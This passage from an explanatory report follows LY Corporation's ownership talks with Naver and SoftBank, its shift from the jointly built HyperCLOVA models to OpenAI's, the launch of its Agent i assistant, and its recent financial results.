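The structure of LY's overseas business also complicated a partial deal. LY owned both the Japanese and Southeast Asian businesses, so Naver could not simply sell its interest in the first and keep the second. An intermediate company wholly owned by LY held LINE Plus, whose subsidiaries ran services in countries including Taiwan, Indonesia and Vietnam. If the partners had split these off, they would still have had to agree on who could use the LINE name. Naver and LY also shared ownership of Webtoon Entertainment, an American company that oversees the webcomics business. Asia Economy's *Line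 Yahoo focuses on 'Z Intermediate'* reported expectations that these interlinked holdings would greatly delay the talks.

Naver could also have accepted a smaller stake in return for annual technology fees. This was unattractive because SoftBank planned for LY to become technologically independent, so the payments might not have lasted long.

On June 20, 2024, Miyakawa told SoftBank's shareholders that the companies had not reached an agreement, according to Asia Economy's *SoftBank on Line Yahoo Incident*. He said they were still discussing security governance and business strategy, and that he could not predict when they would finish.

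LY gave the ministry much the same answer on July 1. It reported that Naver and SoftBank considered it difficult to move capital between them in the short term, and said it would keep working for progress. LY had no power to do more because the shares belonged to its owners.

LY could instead offer changes to its own management, such as its new board with a majority of outside directors. The chief executives of LY and Naver had also been meeting in a committee since April to negotiate the end of the outsourcing, and LY had set up a group-wide board of information security chiefs. These measures dealt more directly with LY's supervision of contractors than a transfer of shares would have.

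Matsumoto said on July 2 that he would examine the report with users' interests in mind and take further measures if necessary. Choi told South Korea's National Assembly the same day that Naver wanted LY to remain a symbol of cooperation between Korean and Japanese companies. She declined to disclose Naver's longer-term strategy, but the company's position was that it would not sell its stake in the short term, according to Asia Economy's *Line Yahoo Report*.

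### The stake since 2024

The talks have not changed the ownership of A Holdings. LY Corporation still reported a 50–50 split in a notice on June 30, 2026.

It is unclear whether the talks continue. The notice does not mention negotiations. In its annual report that month, LY Corporation did not list a change in the capital ties among the main measures completed after the breach, or among the group's four top risks. This may mean LY no longer expects a deal soon, but companies often do not disclose unfinished negotiations.

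SoftBank has a strong position in A Holdings even without more shares. Miyakawa, who led SoftBank's side of the talks, has been president of A Holdings since April 2025, according to the holding company's June 2026 filing on LY Corporation.

LY has meanwhile expanded in South Korea. On June 19, 2026, LAAA Investment, an LY investment vehicle, became the largest shareholder of Kakao Games with 33.43%. The seller, Kakao, which runs South Korea's dominant messaging app, KakaoTalk, kept 14.68%. Kakao Games' share price had fallen since the parties agreed on terms, and some observers had doubted that the purchase would go through.

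Kakao Games received about 300 billion won in new funding, according to 메트로신문's *[특징주] 카카오게임즈, 새 주인 맞고 상한가…라인야후 자금 3000억원 유입* (2026). The newspaper called LAAA a company in which LY "took part", so LAAA may have other investors.

On September 15, Kakao Games' board agreed to acquire 39.56% of Me2on, a casual game maker, for about 98 billion won, according to 이데일리's *카카오게임즈, 캐주얼 게임사 미투온 인수…新 경영체제 첫 M&A* (2026).

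These deals show that LY did not withdraw from South Korea in separating from Naver, but they give little indication of what will happen to Naver's stake. Through its half of A Holdings, Naver now has an indirect interest in a games company that used to belong to one of its main Korean rivals.

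## What is LY's AI strategy, and what became of its work on HyperCLOVA?

LY buys its most capable AI models from outside suppliers and runs smaller ones itself for narrower jobs. It hopes to compete through the services and users it already has. By contrast, LINE planned in 2020 to build a giant Japanese language model with Naver.

### The Japanese HyperCLOVA

In November 2020, LINE and Naver announced a Japanese version of HyperCLOVA, Naver's family of large language models. They planned a model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. This was the same size as GPT-3, which OpenAI had released earlier that year. LINE later reported smaller models, a Japanese one with 39 billion parameters and a multilingual one with 82 billion.

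A language model learns which words tend to go together, for example by predicting the next word in a sentence, so almost any text can serve as training data without being labelled by hand. Yamamoto (2023), in *Evolution of Natural Language Processing Technology*, a report from Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, explains why size seemed so important. GPT-3 models with more than 6.7 billion parameters showed signs of being able to add two-digit numbers, and those with more than roughly 100 billion did so almost perfectly, though nobody had trained them specifically in arithmetic. By late 2021, however, some smaller models could match larger ones, so HyperCLOVA's shortfall in size is weak evidence of its quality.

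Japanese training data mattered because developers built most large models around English. A model trained on little Japanese is likely to write it less naturally and be less reliable on facts about Japan. Japanese also has no spaces between words, which makes it harder for software to split the text correctly into tokens, the units a model processes. Software can split 東京都 (Tokyo Metropolis) correctly into "Tokyo" and "metropolis" or wrongly into "east" and "Kyoto". Software designed for English may also split Japanese into many more tokens, which makes replies slower and more expensive.

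LINE tested its model in public at the Dialogue System Live Competition, a Japanese research contest in which people judge conversations with the entrants' systems. Its HyperCLOVA systems won both tracks in 2021, one for open conversation and one for conversation in a set situation. The wins are good evidence that people preferred talking to HyperCLOVA over the other entries, but weaker evidence of factual accuracy, which matters more in a search engine or shopping assistant.

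Kasahara, Kawahara and colleagues (2022) tested a 6.9-billion-parameter version of HyperCLOVA in *Building a Personalized Dialogue System with Prompt-Tuning*. They were from Waseda University and LINE, which also funded the work. They wanted a chatbot to keep to one character, because a model trained on many people's conversations may name Tokyo as its home in one reply and Kyoto in the next.

The usual remedy, fine-tuning, changes the model's own parameters. Prompt-tuning leaves them unchanged and trains only a short block of numbers placed before the user's message, which takes less computing power. The researchers chose three characters, each with about 525 pairs of remarks and replies, and added more general conversation. They compared HyperCLOVA with GPT2-XL, a Japanese model with 1.3 billion parameters. Five people rated each reply from 1 to 5.

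| Model and training | Fluency | Engagingness | Relevance | Variety of word pairs (automatic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA, prompt-tuned | 3.87 | 3.92 | 3.90 | 0.322 |
| GPT2-XL, prompt-tuned | 3.68 | 3.67 | 3.71 | 0.336 |
| GPT2-XL, fine-tuned | 3.81 | 3.63 | 3.81 | 0.379 |

The human ratings in the table are for conversations related to the characters. HyperCLOVA also came first in general conversation, but it scored lowest on the automatic measure of variety. The researchers attributed the low score to how often it opened replies with back-channelling, the short expressions listeners use to show they are following. People may find these expressions natural even though the automatic measure counts them as repetition.

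I would trust the people over the formula here, but some of the differences were small. HyperCLOVA also had more than five times as many parameters as GPT2-XL, so the study can't separate the benefit of its training from that of its size. HyperCLOVA did worse on consistency, the researchers' main aim. On the character-related conversations, 55 of its 150 replies clearly fitted the character, compared with 40 for the fine-tuned GPT2-XL, but 18 leaned towards contradicting it, compared with 5.

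Naver's own 2021 paper on HyperCLOVA tested a model trained mainly on Korean, so its results are not evidence about the Japanese version.

### From HyperCLOVA to OpenAI

LINE had begun to reduce its reliance on HyperCLOVA before the breach. In April 2023 it transferred its business AI products to Works Mobile Japan, a Naver group company now called LINE WORKS. That August it released two Japanese models, with 1.7 billion and 3.6 billion parameters, which it had developed alongside HyperCLOVA. Anyone could download and adapt them, but they were far smaller than the model LINE had announced in 2020.

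According to LY Corporation, its predecessor Z Holdings signed a contract in July 2023 to use all of OpenAI's APIs, including GPT-4. Z Holdings also gave about 20,000 employees at LINE and Yahoo Japan an internal assistant built on the APIs. Employees could enter confidential information because OpenAI would not use it to train models.

LY then launched a paid chatbot for LINE users that relied on APIs from OpenAI and others, according to LY Corporation's *‘LINE AI Assistant' Brings AI Power to LINE Messenger* (2024). A tool that drafts advertising text also uses OpenAI's API, according to LY Corporation's *LINE Ads Terms of Use for Generative AI services*.

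LY launched the chatbot on February 22, 2024, twelve days before the ministry issued its first guidance on the breach. The separation from Naver may have hastened the end of LY's work with HyperCLOVA, but LY was already choosing other models for important products.

LY's break with Naver's technology in March 2026 presumably ended any use of the jointly built Japanese model in LY's own operations, though LY does not name HyperCLOVA in its account of the separation. Naver has since developed HyperCLOVA X, a newer family of models that it offers to other companies. The exceptions to the separation would still allow LY to buy access to these models as an ordinary customer, but there is no public evidence that it does.

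Some of the people remain, including LY's technology chief, Park Euivin. Park worked on search at NHN Japan and Naver Japan before joining LINE, according to LY Corporation's *Keynote* (2026). Ryouta Namiki, who came from Yahoo Japan, runs the company-wide AI platform.

LY now sends difficult tasks to an outside provider's model, specialised tasks to a model it runs itself, and privacy-sensitive tasks to a model on the user's device, according to its *Tech-Verse 2026_Keynote* (2026). LY presents this mainly as a way to control costs. This approach could also make a supplier easier to replace, although LY would still need an outside model for the hardest tasks.

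SoftBank would be an obvious alternative supplier. SoftBank (2026) announced that from June 2026 it would sell AI services based on Sarashina, a Japanese language model from its subsidiary SB Intuitions. It aimed them at companies and local governments that want control over their data. LY has not said that it uses Sarashina. SoftBank Group, LY's ultimate parent, has also invested heavily in OpenAI, LY's known outside supplier, so it has an interest in OpenAI's success.

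### Agent i

LY launched Agent i in April 2026, combining Yahoo! JAPAN's AI Assistant and LINE AI under one brand. Users open it from a tab in LINE or from beside the search box on Yahoo! JAPAN. It began with seven specialised agents, including ones for shopping, outings and weather, according to LY Corporation's *An AI that supports everyday life is now available*.

At launch, Agent i mostly answered questions and made suggestions. LY also wants it to carry out tasks, such as making reservations, buying things and following up afterwards. LY plans to do this by connecting Agent i with LINE Official Accounts, which more than a million companies and shops use to reach customers.

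The shopping agent shows how LY expects people to use the service. If someone wants an air conditioner, the agent asks about the room and the budget, then searches on their behalf. For a rice cooker, it suggests features to compare. It can also suggest sets of goods, such as equipment for a first camping trip, to people who are only browsing. The user decides whether to buy.

LY bases its case for this agent partly on its own surveys, which are weaker evidence than they look. The slides *LINEヤフーの提供するAI Agentの概要と方針* (葭沢, 2026) put the share of online shoppers who struggle to find products at 49.45%, adding the 27.11% who had trouble finding something suitable to the 22.34% who couldn't decide what they wanted. But respondents could choose more than one answer, so the sum may count some of them twice, and the true share could be between 27% and 49%. Almost 45% reported no particular difficulty.

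葭沢, the LY executive in charge of AI agents, also faced questions about neutrality at a government hearing on consumer protection on July 17, 2026. According to Cabinet Office minutes (2026), the executive said the agent ranks products by how well they match a request, using past purchases, clicks and ratings. The executive also said that companies cannot pay to rank higher and that LY's staff do not alter the ranking.

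Paid ads can still appear beside the recommendations. LY Corporation (2025) lists Agent i's answers among the places where it may show ads during a trial. This is consistent with the executive's statement if LY keeps ads separate from the ranking, but users will need to be able to tell ads from recommendations. A ranking based on past sales also favours products that are already popular, even if nobody pays for placement.

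### What Agent i may remember

Agent i personalises its answers by drawing on data from more than 100 LY services and building a memory of each user. The LY executive gave the example of a parent who buys football boots for one child. If the agent also knows about a younger brother, it might suggest a smaller, softer ball for him.

Users can see and delete everything in this memory, according to the Cabinet Office minutes. As of July 2026, LY did not store particularly sensitive information there, such as health problems or allergies. Its engineers have built five safeguards, including one that hides personal data and one that protects against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions to trick an AI system.

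These rules give users more control than they had over the data in the 2023 breach, but they have limits. Deleting something from an agent's memory does not necessarily delete the purchase record or search history it came from. The rule on health information applies only to what the agent remembers, so it doesn't stop someone from typing a medical question that LY or its supplier must process. The promise that OpenAI would not train on confidential information covered LY's internal assistant and may not cover every public product.

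LY's plans for private messages need the most care. When it launched Agent i, LY said it would add a "Mood Analysis" feature to LINE, which would study a user's relationships with friends and suggest things to say based on earlier chats. Those chats fall under the secrecy of communications. Consent from the user who turns the feature on may not cover the friend they are messaging, and LY did not explain in the launch announcement how it would handle this.

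### AI at work

LY has required all employees to use AI since July 2025. It aimed to double productivity within three years and began with common tasks such as research, meetings and documents. Idezawa said on LY Corporation's blog that employees should put the time they save into new services.

In April 2026, LY adopted three new values: "10x Faster", "Disrupt and Reinvent" and "Uncompromising Pursuit of No. 1". In LY Corporation's *Why 10x Faster?*, Idezawa argues that aiming only to double its speed might leave the company with its old ways of working. He considers automatic meeting minutes useful but of little value in themselves, and wants teams to design their work around AI from the start. Jungho Shin, the product chief, thinks other companies may disrupt LY if it does not change.

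Shin compares the moment to 2011, when a team created LINE in a month and a half. More recently, LY could take six months to a year to plan and launch a service. To shorten that time, it offered employees up to ¥10 million for prototypes of new agents and later raised the total prize pool to ¥50 million, according to Washinmura's *LY Corp. Expands AI Agent Prototyping Task Force for Agent i Development* (2026).

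The winning idea was an agent that helps friends agree on a date. LY had planned to launch it by June 2026, but it reached LINE's section for experimental features only in October (ケータイ Watch, *LINE、AIが日程調整を代行する新機能「日程調整エージェント」 カレンダー連動で回答"提案"も*, 2026). Agent i Biz, which helps companies run ads and official accounts, was due in August and arrived in late October (GameBusiness.jp, *LINEヤフーが法人向けAIエージェント「Agent i Biz」提供開始、広告とLINE公式アカウントの運用を対話で支援*, 2026). LY released a separate Agent i app for iPhones on November 10, but the Android version was still to come (ケータイ Watch, *LINEヤフー、「Agent i」iOSアプリ提供開始*, 2026). Delays of a few months are common in software, and these products may still have come out sooner than they would have under LY's old process, but they came nowhere near ten times faster than planned.

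LY's internal figures look better. By mid-2026, AI generated 20% of its code, and each engineer produced 1.5 times as much code as before. An AI agent halved the work of planning software tests at the subsidiary LINE Yahoo Communications, and the company wants to raise the saving to 80% by 2027, according to Washinmura's *Full-scale Introduction of AI Agent to Automate QA Processes* (2026).

The amount of code is a poor measure of productivity, because programmers can solve the same problem with more lines or fewer. LY's engineers seem aware of this, since a session at their 2026 conference was about why AI had not reduced the workload as much as people had expected.

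### How strong is LY's advantage?

Idezawa believes the company closest to its users will win. In *CEO Message*, he names two strengths: a wide range of everyday services and one of Japan's largest groups of users. LY can use one service to learn what people need and another to help them. He also thinks LY understands local life better than global companies do, especially in Japan but also in Taiwan and Thailand.

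In the interview about the new values, he called this advantage "time-bound", meaning that LY must turn its reach into useful AI products before competitors win over the same people.

LY counts about 100 million users, and its earlier AI assistants already had 8.6 million daily users, according to Travel Voice's *LINE Yahoo integrates communication windows into AI agents*. That is a large audience for an AI product in Japan, but only about 9% of LY's users. The daily figure also covers features built into LINE and Yahoo! JAPAN, so many people may have used them in passing without choosing LY as their AI assistant. There is still room to grow, since only 16% of the 10,000 people in LY's January 2026 survey regularly used generative AI in daily life.

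Idezawa is in a hurry because AI threatens LY's search business. The executive in charge of agents called AI a destructive innovation for web search, since people can ask a chatbot instead of typing keywords. LY's revenue from search ads fell 9.5% in the last quarter of 2025, according to LY Corporation's *Q3 FY2025 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Chatbots may not explain the whole decline, but LY needs to replace the income either way.

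AI answers could provide one if ads in them sell well, but in February 2026 LY was deliberately limiting AI to between 10% and 20% of its search results while it improved the ads. LY wants to move ten times faster, but it may lose advertising revenue if it expands AI answers too quickly. Users may get their answers elsewhere if it waits.

LY's accounts for the year to March 2026 don't yet show a large gain from AI. Revenue in the media business, which includes search, rose only 0.4%, while its adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit before depreciation and certain other items, fell 2.2%, partly because of spending on generative AI. Group operating profit rose 8.3% to ¥341.3 billion, according to LY Corporation's *2026年３月期 決算短信〔ＩＦＲＳ〕(連結)* (2026). But this profit included a one-off accounting gain of ¥61.4 billion from taking control of LINE MAN, a delivery business in Southeast Asia. Without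 that gain, operating profit would have fallen by about 11%.

The same gain makes LY's latest results look worse than they probably are. Profit fell to ¥92.9 billion in the six months to September 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *LY Corporation H1 Profit Drops* (2026), but the gain had raised profit in the same period of 2025. LY has since raised its forecast, and the analyst note in Morningstar's *4689* cited a better mix of businesses and tighter cost control.

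The best financial evidence for Idezawa's argument is that revenue from businesses' official accounts grew 15.3% in the year to March. These businesses already pay LY to reach customers, and may pay more for agents that answer questions and take bookings. But most of that growth came before Agent i, so it is stronger evidence for the value of LY's reach than for the value of its AI.

Buying access to outside models is a sensible choice for a company of LY's size. It has not been very expensive so far; LY put AI costs in the media business at a little over ¥1 billion for the last quarter of 2025. Building a leading model would probably cost far more, and LY plans to spend only about ¥350 billion on all capital investment outside its financial businesses from fiscal 2026 to fiscal 2028.

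The greater risk is that LY's suppliers also compete for its users. In May 2026 Yahoo! Shopping became the first general online mall in Japan to offer its products inside ChatGPT, where people can search for them without registering, according to Washinmura's *Yahoo! Shopping Integrates with 'Apps in ChatGPT' to Enable Conversational Product Discovery* (2026). This may bring LY's merchants more sales, but it also lets people search LY's mall through OpenAI's assistant instead of Agent i.
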